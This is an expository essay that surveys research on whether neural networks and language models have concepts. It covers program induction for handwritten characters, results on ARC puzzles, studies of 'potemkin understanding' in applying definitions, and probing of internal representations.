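The origin account doesn't clearly settle what the hybrid is, because the picture was made from a photograph of a cat and a photograph of an elephant. Ordinary objects would make a better test. A cat-shaped cushion only looks like a cat, while a cat curled up asleep is still a cat even though its outline is closer to a cushion's. An observer who relied on outline alone would get both wrong, however high their shape bias. Artefacts raise the same problem, since a fish-shaped bottle opener is still a bottle opener.

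People's answers to the hybrids do not show that they would make these mistakes. They had only the picture and a fifth of a second, and under those conditions shape may be the best evidence of what kind of thing an object is. The experiments with children are more informative because they changed what the child knew about the object. None of these network studies included a comparable change. An experimenter could teach a vision-language model the word "dax" from one photograph, as Landau and colleagues did with children, and then add eyes to the object or describe it as a tool. If adding eyes made the model apply the word only to objects with a matching texture, it would be behaving like young children, but Smith's explanation, a learned association between eyes and texture, might account for both.

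## Handwritten characters and grid puzzles: concepts as procedures

The networks in the previous section sorted pictures by outline or texture, with no information about how either came about. Handwriting is a good test of the procedure account because people make letters with a sequence of pen movements that researchers can record.

### From one image to a drawing program

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, described a model that represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program consists of strokes, each lasting from when the pen touches the paper until it lifts. Each stroke consists of simpler movements separated by brief pauses. Relations specify where a stroke begins, such as at the end of an earlier stroke or somewhere along it. A program for a capital T might draw a horizontal line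 and then a vertical line down from its middle.

Running the program produces an example of the character. Each run adds a little random variation to the movements and starting points, may stretch or tilt the whole character, and then inks the path. The model multiplies three probabilities:

P(program, drawing, image) = P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

The first is the probability of the program, which is higher if the program uses common movements. The second is the probability that a run of the program produces these strokes, and the third is the probability that the strokes leave this pattern of ink. The model had learned these probabilities from 30 alphabets, using recordings of people's pen movements as well as the finished images.

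When the model gets a single image of an unfamiliar character, it has to work backwards from the ink to the strokes that produced it. A fast search proposes several ways to divide the ink into strokes, and a slower one adjusts the most promising. The model then scores the candidates with the formula. In one published example, the five best programs had log-probabilities of −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723. Because these are logarithms, the first program is vastly more probable than even the second.

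To draw a new example, the model runs a program again with fresh variation. To classify a new image, it works out how probable that image is, given the old one:

P(new image | old image) ≈ Σ P(program | old image) × P(new image | program)

The sum runs over the candidate programs. Suppose the old image is a neat X. One program, *cross*, draws two straight lines that cross in the middle. Another, *touch*, draws > and then <, so that their points meet. The probabilities below are invented:

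| | *Cross* | *Touch* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before seeing the X | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of producing this X | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Product of the two | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Probability after seeing the X | 0.964 | 0.036 |

*Touch* is less likely to produce a neat X because the two points have to meet exactly. Bayes' rule gives the last row by dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.028.

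The two programs can also be used to score new images, such as a careless X whose lines cross near the top and a neat X with a small gap in the middle. *Cross* produces the careless X with probability 0.02 and *touch* with probability 0.0005, since both points would have to slip by the same amount. Its score is 0.964 × 0.02 + 0.036 × 0.0005, or about 0.0193. *Cross* never produces the X with the gap and *touch* produces it with probability 0.02, so its score is 0.036 × 0.02, or about 0.0007. The careless X scores 27 times higher, although the X with the gap may match the original on more pixels.

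The model can use the same scores to choose between characters. Suppose it has also seen one Y, and the probability of the careless X given that example is 0.001. If the two characters are equally common, the probability that the new image is an X is 0.0193 / (0.0193 + 0.001), or about 95%.

The model infers a likely procedure for drawing an image, much as people infer that a cookie has been bitten, but it has no information about how the image was actually drawn. It would probably also infer a program for spilled ink in the shape of an A. It therefore implements the procedure account rather than the origin account.

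### People, programs and networks in 2015

Lake and colleagues tested the model on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In each trial, the model received one image of a new character and had to pick out another example of it from among 20 characters of the same alphabet. None of the test alphabets appeared in the training data.

| | Errors |
| --- | --- |
| Program model | 3.3% |
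| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network (trained to compare pairs of images) | 8.0% |
| Program model without learned knowledge of how examples vary | 11.0% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Program model limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Direct comparison of the images | 38.8% |
| Guessing | 95% |

The 40 participants answered quickly and weren't rewarded for accuracy, so people can probably do better than a 4.5% error rate. The program model also needed less training data than the ordinary network. With only five alphabets for training, its error rate was about 4%, compared with about 23% for the network.

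The researchers then had people and the model draw new examples of a character, and asked judges which set came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right 49% of the time with invented characters meant to fit an unfamiliar alphabet.

Judges who watched films of the characters being drawn did somewhat better, at 59%. Their score rose to 71% when the researchers randomised the model's learned preferences about the order and direction of strokes. The films are the best evidence that the model had captured something about how people write, since a finished character shows little of the order in which its strokes were drawn. But the model had no explicit knowledge of symmetry or parallel lines, and did not represent the bar across a 7 as optional.

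### One-shot learning since then

Researchers soon reported much lower error rates for neural networks, but many had made the test easier. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum explain in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) that the popular version mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and added rotated characters to the training set as new characters. One well-known type of network had an error rate of 4.0% on that version, 13.7% on the original, and about 30% on the original when trained on five alphabets. Another reached 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, but only with rotated and distorted training images, and it could only compare characters.

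In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, Zou and Kurtz (2024) describe deep networks as close to optimal at one-shot classification. High accuracy on Omniglot therefore no longer suggests that a system uses anything like a drawing program.

A model can draw convincing characters without representing strokes, as Zou and Kurtz's does. It treats the ink in a single image as a cloud of points, fits ten overlapping blobs to the cloud and samples more points from them. It compares two characters by counting the points that match and subtracting a penalty for those that don't, which makes it a similarity model. To draw, it trains a small neural network on many such samples and thins the output to lines.

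Judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, the same as for the program model. Only 20 judges took part, and thinning the output presumably helped it look hand-drawn. Its classification was much worse, with a 29% error rate among 20 characters from one alphabet. Still, a system can evidently produce believable letters without representing how anyone writes them.

Drawing may also be too easy a test because of how the Omniglot characters were collected. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out that the people who drew them had to copy an example as accurately as possible. A machine can match such drawings by varying the example slightly, even if it hasn't learned how far a character can change before it becomes a different one.

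Turning an image back into a program has remained harder than recognising it. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025) reports that vision-language models, including GPT-4o, had limited success at reconstructing characters as mathematical curves. A model trained for the task on modern characters could also reconstruct ancient ones. GPT-4o is now an old model. Also, curves that reproduce a letter's appearance may not match the pen strokes used to write it.

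### Programs for every concept?

*Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026), a survey written in 2022 as a master's project, argues that programs could represent concepts in general, not only letters. People build complex concepts from simple ones, as when they imagine a cow with pink zebra stripes, and programs can similarly call other programs. A program can also represent causes, since its inputs determine its output, and one that makes random choices can generate many different instances of a concept.

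Parab distinguishes two ways of using programs. In one, a program states a rule that picks out or generates the instances of a single concept. In the other, the programs for several concepts depend on one another, so the program for *green* has to fit the fact that mixing blue and yellow makes green.

Some evidence suggests that people learn this way outside handwriting. In *People infer recursive visual concepts from just a few examples* (2019), people saw a few figures that grow by repeating the same step at ever smaller scales. They recognised and produced new examples much as a program-learning model did, although the researchers had given the model substantial knowledge about the possible concepts.

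An obvious objection is that nobody has written a program for most everyday concepts. Lake and colleagues suggested that tools, vehicles and spoken words might be suitable, since they are made of parts in definite relations. It is much harder to see what the program for *coffee* or *cat* would be. A program that draws cats well does not specify what makes an animal a cat, and it would classify a cat-shaped cushion as one. Newer tests of one-shot learning use such concepts. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) shows a system one photograph of an unfamiliar species and a few of related species, then tests whether it can recognise other individuals.

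Parab's argument that concepts are programs also excludes almost nothing until someone specifies the programming language, because programs can express any structure that a computer can use, including the exemplar formula from the first section. Program learners generally prefer short programs, and the language determines which programs are short. If a learner sees one wobbly round figure, the shortest program may draw a circle in a language with a circle command, but a polygon in a language with only straight lines. Parab leaves open which basic commands people start with.

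Lake and colleagues built into their handwriting model the idea that characters consist of strokes with starting points and relations, and called this causal structure "prewired". *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) describes a successor that replaced much of the hand-built part with neural networks. Its error rate was 5.7%, compared with 3.3% for the original. The paper attributes the original's advantage largely to its rigid rules about how strokes join. The hand-built part therefore accounted for some of the original's accuracy, though 5.7% is still good.

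One way around the problem is to have a neural network supply the commands. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), a vision-language model names the objects and properties in a few example pictures, and a search then combines them into a rule that separates positive from negative examples. This makes programs usable on ordinary photographs. But if the rule is "contains a cat", the result depends on what the network labels a cat, and the program doesn't explain what makes something a cat.

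### Pask on agreement and understanding

The claim that concepts are procedures predates these models. Gordon Pask, who worked in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), defended it in the 1970s. Manning (2021), in *What is conversation theory?*, quotes him as saying that a concept is "a procedure for doing something, not a class". Pask rejected the comparison of a concept to a file in a cabinet. Manning describes the procedure as a loop in which a person tests whether some condition holds, acts if it doesn't, and tests again until it does. A student might examine samples to check that fool's gold isn't gold, report to the teacher, and try again if the teacher isn't satisfied.

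Pask also distinguished agreement from understanding. The blog post *Pask — Conversation Theory Primer* illustrates this with a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. A teacher and a learner agree if their models of the oscillator obey the same law, even if they built those models from different parts. To understand the topic, the learner must also be able to derive it from the topics it depends on, and to get back to those topics from it. In one test, called teachback, the tutor plays the student, and the learner explains both the topic and how they arrived at the explanation.

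The distinction helps with the first section's question of whether dividing by two and checking the last digit are one concept of an even number or two. On Pask's view, they are two procedures for the same topic, so people who use them agree. Someone who can only check the last digit does not yet understand even numbers. That person would also need to see that every digit before the last contributes an even amount because ten is even, and be able to work back from this fact to division by two.

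Pask's criterion for two people having the same concept is less clear. According to Manning, their procedures must correspond one to one, and division and checking the last digit do not obviously correspond in that way. Requiring understanding as well would make the standard very demanding, since few coffee drinkers could reconstruct what they know about coffee from botany and chemistry, let alone reconstruct botany and chemistry from what they know about coffee.

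Manning (2025), in *A Concept Must Be Some Kind of Process*, restates the view as an alternative to treating concepts as mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. On this account, a concept is a process that keeps a set of related topics coherent as people keep talking about them, and it isn't located in anyone's head. A child and a barista would presumably share the concept of coffee if they could keep their talk about decaf and chicory consistent.

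This fits the way people settle disputes about words, but such a process is hard to distinguish from an ability that two people exercise together. Also, a person alone on an island can still think about coffee. Pask answered that one person can both ask and answer, but this uses the word "conversation" much more broadly than usual.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Two solvers can also agree on the answer to a puzzle while using different rules. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as *inside and outside*. In early tests people solved 91% of them and GPT-4 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4,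 and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three newer models to complete the grid and state their rule in words. The models received each puzzle either as a picture or as text in which a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour.

In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 and a human participant both gave this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule fits all the examples, but only because of how someone happened to number the colours. In another puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

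The team classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. These are the results when the models could also run Python code:

| | Correct grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
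| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw only pictures, completed 73% of the grids correctly at the first attempt, and about 7% of their correct answers used an unintended or wrong rule. So the models' scores overstated how often they had found the intended rule when they were given text, but understated it when they were given images, because they often stated the right rule and could not carry it out. With images, the models had trouble even recognising the size of the grid.

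A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but in over 90% of the cases the team checked, the grid matched the rule. The comparison with people is less certain. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, people's share of unintended rules would be 26%, about the same as o3's, so the true gap may be smaller than the reported one. People also could not exploit the numbering, because their colours had no numbers.

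An unintended rule fits everything the solver has seen, so it isn't exactly a mistake. Changing something that shouldn't matter can expose it. For example, renumbering the colours leaves the puzzle the same for a person but can change the answer that Gemini's rule produces. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on the original ARC puzzles and their successors suggest that models do depend on the standard numbering.

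### Later models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (*PotARCin*, 2026) tested later models on the original ARC training puzzles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 84–89% of the grids correctly. The researchers then asked the models to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways: writing it as a program, judging whether new pairs of grids follow it, inventing a pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working back from a finished grid to a possible starting one.

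The five models in the study passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Some drop is expected when a model must pass every test, since one that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five 44% of the time. But the extra tests also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 completed fewer grids than MiniMax M2.5, 63% against 73%, yet passed all five tests on nearly twice as many puzzles. Models also sometimes contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

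On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time and wrote a correct program for 6–25%. Writing a program is the most direct evidence of having a procedure, so these scores are stronger evidence than the completed grids. However, the team kept a puzzle if just one of two or three colleagues could complete its grid, and did not measure how well people do on the other five tests. Most of the models also ran at low effort, and newer ones have since replaced them.

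In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each with three worked examples and ten test grids, and gave them to open-weight models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Slips in carrying out a correct rule could explain some of this gap, since a solver that gets each grid right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The rest probably comes from rules that work for some grids and not others.

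The team also compared the model's internal activity after it had read the examples for different puzzles. Each comparison matched one puzzle with a second that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and a third that did not. In the middle layers, the activity for the first puzzle was closer to the second than to the third up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For puzzles that shared a concept, such as *inside and outside*, the figure in the same layer was 64%. Nobody has altered this activity to see whether the answers change, so the model may not rely on it.

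The weaker grouping by concept is a problem for the procedure account as well as for the model. In one puzzle about *inside*, the solver must recolour the objects in a container, and in another it must remove the cells between two lines. These procedures share only one step, the way they select things. A solver could learn both and still fail on a third puzzle about *inside*, unless it had learned that step in a form it could reuse.

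## Stating a definition and applying it: tests of language models

A language model can usually state the definition of a haiku or a Nash equilibrium, but that alone doesn't settle whether it has the concept. Even if the definitional account is right, and a poem is a haiku if it meets the definition, a reader who knows the definition still has to apply it to poems. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models state a definition correctly and then fail to use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

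### Seven models and 32 concepts

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Most of these have textbook definitions, so the definitional account should fit them better than it fits coffee or cats. Seven models defined every concept: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%.

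The models then had three tasks. In classification, they decided whether an example fell under the concept. Half of the literary and game-theory examples did. For biases, the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. In generation, the models invented examples that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and containing the word "gravity". In editing, they changed an example so that it fell under the concept or no longer did.

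In one failure reported by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a correct definition of an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but failed to apply it to a poem. The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing last word of the third line had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o supplied "soft", and then correctly classified "out" and "soft" as not rhyming. "Soft" sounds rather like "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the neighbouring lines instead of following the scheme.

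The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification the researchers double this share, because someone tossing a coin would get half the answers right:

classification rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 1 means that a model did no better than the coin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misclassified about 25% of the examples, for instance, which gives a rate of 0.49. Over all seven models the rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (One version of the paper prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates average 0.55 in that version too.)

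These are the plain error rates, without any doubling, averaged over the seven models:

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Failure rates varied widely by subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to invent an example from game theory, but no model failed much more than a quarter of the time when inventing examples of biases. Four-fifths of the edited examples came from game theory, so the overall rate of 0.40 for editing mostly reflects that subject.

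### Why an exam for people may not suit a machine

Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to criticise benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. Many of these questions come from school and professional exams. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

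The paper turns this into a formal argument. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives every possible example x the value 1 if it falls under the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every f in H:

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

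Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways, and a machine interprets it in a fourth:

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Is a 5-8-5 poem about tax a haiku? | Is a 5-7-5 poem about tax a haiku? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | no | yes |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | yes | no |
| Any three lines | yes | yes |
| Three short lines about nature (the machine's) | no | no |

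Asking whether the 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is enough to test people, because only those who interpret the concept correctly say no. The machine also says no, but because of the poem's subject, and it then wrongly rejects the 5-7-5 poem. It therefore has potemkin understanding, which means it correctly answers the keystone questions (those that are enough to test people) but interprets the concept wrongly.

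Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams for people are valid for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. An exam also works under a weaker condition, that every interpretation that only machines have leads to a wrong answer on at least one question. An examiner who knows about such an interpretation can add a question to catch it, such as the 5-7-5 poem, but teachers know much more about the mistakes students typically make than about those models make. The researchers also simulated longer tests, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. The models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

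Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, raise a similar worry about the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. A law graduate's high score is good evidence that they have relevant experience and can handle new cases. GPT-4 has no experience of legal practice, and its score may not reflect the same ability to generalise.

### Would people do better?

The argument assumes that people who can define a concept don't fail to apply it in these ways. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to human participants for comparison. Instead, they give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions for an exam without being able to use them. The writer still guesses that people would fail less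 often than the models did, which seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

A human comparison is especially important because the formal argument treats any slip as a wrong interpretation, even when a person knows the rule for haikus and miscounts one line. Some of the tasks make slips likely. A Shakespearean sonnet needs fourteen lines of iambic pentameter in a fixed rhyme scheme, and many people who can explain this could not write one on demand. Models given pictures of grid puzzles also often stated the right rule but could not apply it. The poem that needed a rhyme for "out" is stronger evidence because the task required only one word and GPT-4o had all the knowledge it needed.

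Some of the generation tasks were also harder than the concept required, because a genuine example could still break one of the extra conditions. For symmetric games, in which the players' payoffs depend only on their strategies, one possible condition was that no number appear twice in the payoff table. No symmetric game can meet this condition, since two players who choose the same action must get the same payoff. But this problem affects only one concept in nine, so it can't explain a failure rate of 71%.

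The right answers for the biases are debatable too, since the psychologists had to judge from a stranger's post whether the writer showed a bias such as naive cynicism. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of the Reddit posts but only 9% of the game-theory examples, where it could work out the answer.

Another criticism in the LessWrong post is that doubling inflates the error rates. Doubling has a purpose, because guessing between two answers gives 50% errors, so a 27% error rate is more than halfway to guessing. But doubling also makes classification look like the hardest task, although the models made fewer errors on it than on the others. The post's corrected table understates the rates for generating and editing, because it halves them even though the researchers had never doubled them.

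### What newer models do with definitions

The newest models in the study's tables are DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both released in January 2025, and o3-mini was included only in the self-consistency tests described below. One illustration names a slightly later model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the tables have no results for it. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the ABAB finding, along with the untested claim that no human who could give the definition would fail in the same way.

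Related experiments suggest that the best current models rarely misapply a simple definition once they have it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave three models 1,244 questions in which the prompt assigned a new meaning to a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the new definition, the two GPT models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition did change their answers. But applying a definition given in the question is much easier than writing a sonnet, so these results don't show that the gap between stating a definition and applying it has closed on the original tasks.

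Models made many more mistakes when a document used a familiar word in a special sense and they had not seen its definition. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause required the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that this covered a similar name that was not on the list. Many people would presumably make the same mistake. On questions about invented business vocabularies, GPT-6 Astra got 37% wrong when a common word had a new meaning, but only 4% when a word had its usual meaning.

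Wu and Xiao also had DeepSeek V4 Flash write its own definition of each term before answering. It got 70% of these questions right with no definition, 71% with its own and 97% with the one from the source. Its own definitions corrected 86 answers but made 79 right answers wrong. Stating a definition therefore helps little if it defines a different concept with the same name. In real contracts, even the right definition fixed only about half of the errors, though some of those errors may be faults in the answer key. Two models checked 20 of the contract questions, and both agreed with the key on only 13.

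Newer models are also unreliable at recognising correct definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and falsified each one by deleting a phrase or replacing some words with related ones. Most of the five models they tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient and often accepted a definition after identifying a problem with it.

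The false definitions may have been too easy to spot. One described an ontology as the "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which sounds wrong even to someone who doesn't know the term. Some of the models' objections to the correct definitions may also have been fair, since a standard can be badly worded. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a model's judgment of a definition as a sign that it has the concept.

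### Concepts that models cannot put into words

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) takes up Wittgenstein's question of why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee by testing which concepts one model can convey to another. The first model follows an instruction to label texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second model sees the texts and labels and writes an instruction that would produce those labels. The researchers then label new texts with the original and reconstructed instructions and measure how well the labels match.

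The researchers tested about 1,200 concepts on models of different sizes. The concepts that models could already convey mostly depended on local patterns, like the ending of a joke. Larger models were better at conveying concepts that depended on a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent, and the researchers expect stronger models to manage them. Performance on other concepts, such as "comic voice", seemed to reach a limit, and many of these concepts involved identity or awareness of social groups. Adding examples to the instructions helped little.

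People showed moderate or high agreement on 76% of the concepts that seemed to have a limit. If people share a concept of comic voice, they evidently don't need a definition that a model could follow. But the limits are projections from existing models, and matching labels are only modest evidence that a model has conveyed the intended concept. If the first model had labelled the longer texts "yes", the second could have learned that rule and matched the labels well.

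### Whether a model's answers fit together

Someone with a single concept of slant rhyme, or near rhyme, should normally accept the slant rhymes they make up. Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, and later asked each model to classify the ones it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, did so 2% of the time or less.

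By Machery's criterion, a person's conflicting verdicts indicate two concepts only if the person treats both verdicts as equally authoritative. The researchers could have tested this by showing GPT-4o both of its answers and asking which was right. If it reliably chose one, it would be more natural to credit it with a single concept that it sometimes misapplies.

The researchers also used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. A model that answered one correctly had to write five related questions, answer them, make a subtly wrong version of each answer, and grade all the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which the researchers double to 0.62 and call a lower bound. They reason that a wrong grade shows a misunderstanding just as a wrong answer does, and that the test misses mistakes the model makes in both answering and grading.

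In their own example, a model said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected this answer. The answer was right, because the two share great-great-grandparents, so the model's mistake was in grading it. But the lower-bound argument applies to the plain 31%, not to the doubled figure. The argument also assumes that the altered answers really were wrong. This may partly explain why o3-mini, which was so consistent about its own examples, had an error rate of 33% here.

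The abstract of a January 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, proposes testing models with methods developed for infants, animals and people with brain injuries. It argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

A thinker with concepts may group things in much the same way whatever the task. To test this, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), gave people and GPT-3 three tasks involving 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. In one, people listed features, such as having claws, and others checked which features applied to which items. Another task was to choose which of two items was more similar to a third, and the last was to rate the similarity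 of every pair from 1 to 7.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a map with similar things close together, and then aligned the maps much as one aligns triangles to compare their shapes. This table gives the share of the variation in distances on one map that the other accounts for:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
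| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

GPT-3's groupings clearly depended more on the task. The comparison with people is less direct than it looks, because different people did each task, some in Dutch and some in English, and the researchers pooled their answers. The figures therefore show what groups of people have in common, not how consistent each person is. Tools and reptiles are so different that a map can score well mainly by separating them. GPT-3 is also long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

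Later studies have mostly compared models with people instead of comparing one model's answers across tasks. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. The ratings from GPT-4, its successors and DeepSeek-V3 were structured more like people's ratings than GPT-3.5's were. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 models describing abstract concepts gave more verbal associations than people do and mentioned emotions and inner states less often, and that model size does not explain this difference.

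### Ability or internal model

Researchers can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether a model understands anything. Chen and colleagues trace such disputes to different accounts of understanding. An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do, while a model-based account defines it by what the system has inside, such as a representation of how one thing depends on another. Some philosophers also require conscious experience or the right kind of history, which the historical account requires for concepts.

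Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements for particular times, such as one and two seconds. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the object falls for 1.5 seconds, EQUATION predicts about 11 metres, while LOOK-UP may have no entry.

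On a model-based account, EQUATION has the better claim to understand falling objects because it represents how distance depends on time. The same can be true on an ability-based account if the relevant ability includes handling new cases. LOOK-UP would score better on familiar questions. A language model that recites a definition, or gives the accepted answer about Keil's raccoon, may likewise be retrieving something it has read.

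The tests in this section support different claims:

| Test | Claim about ability | Claim about an internal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciting a definition | can produce the right words | hardly any support, since retrieval would be enough |
| Classifying, generating and editing | can or can't apply the definition in tasks like these | weak support, since a slip can look like a wrong rule |
| Following a new definition | can apply a rule it has just read | some support, since ordinary usage gives a different answer |
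| Judging its own examples | is or isn't consistent between making and judging | indirect support |
| Comparing groupings across tasks | does or doesn't group things alike in different tasks | indirect support |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from the contradictions that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a language model may lack a stable conceptual core. Both claims are about what is inside the model, but the only evidence for them is the model's answers. GPT-4o might have had a single, good representation of rhyme that affected its judgement of "soft" but not its choice of the word. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to say someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they regularly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed that the law was stored in their memory. To establish what GPT-4o lacked,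 researchers would have to find its representation of rhyme and check whether that representation was active while the model was completing the poem.

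## Inside language models: whether one representation covers many variants

Researchers could not tell from GPT-4o's answers alone whether it lacked a good representation of rhyme, but they can also record and change what happens inside a network. These methods could show whether a model handles decaf, espresso and instant granules through one internal representation of coffee or through separate memories of each.

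### Finding a direction and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. We can treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. If sentences about coffee fall on one side of this space and sentences about other drinks fall on the opposite side, some direction in the space separates them.

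One way to find the direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that sees only the activations x and calculates a score:

score = w · x + b

The weights w give the direction, w · x measures how far the point lies along it, and b sets the boundary. A positive score means "coffee". A simpler method subtracts the average activations for one group from the average for the other.

Suppose a network has only two activations after processing a description of a drink. The first, x₁, depends on the plant the drink comes from, and the second, x₂, depends on how roasted it tastes. The rest of the network does not use x₁ and outputs "coffee" whenever x₂ is positive.

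| Drink | Activations (x₁, x₂) | Probe for the plant: x₁ − 2 | Probe for the taste: x₂ | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter coffee | (5, 1) | 3 | 1 | coffee |
| Espresso | (3, 3) | 1 | 3 | coffee |
| Black tea | (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | not coffee |
| Lemonade | (−1, −3) | −3 | −3 | not coffee |

Both probes sort all four drinks perfectly. To find out which direction the network uses, we have to intervene by changing the activations and letting the rest of the network run. If we subtract 4 from x₁, filter coffee moves to (1, 1). The plant probe now rejects it, but the network still answers "coffee". If we subtract 4 from x₂ instead, filter coffee moves to (5, −3) and the answer changes. The network represents the plant, but that representation has no effect on its answer.

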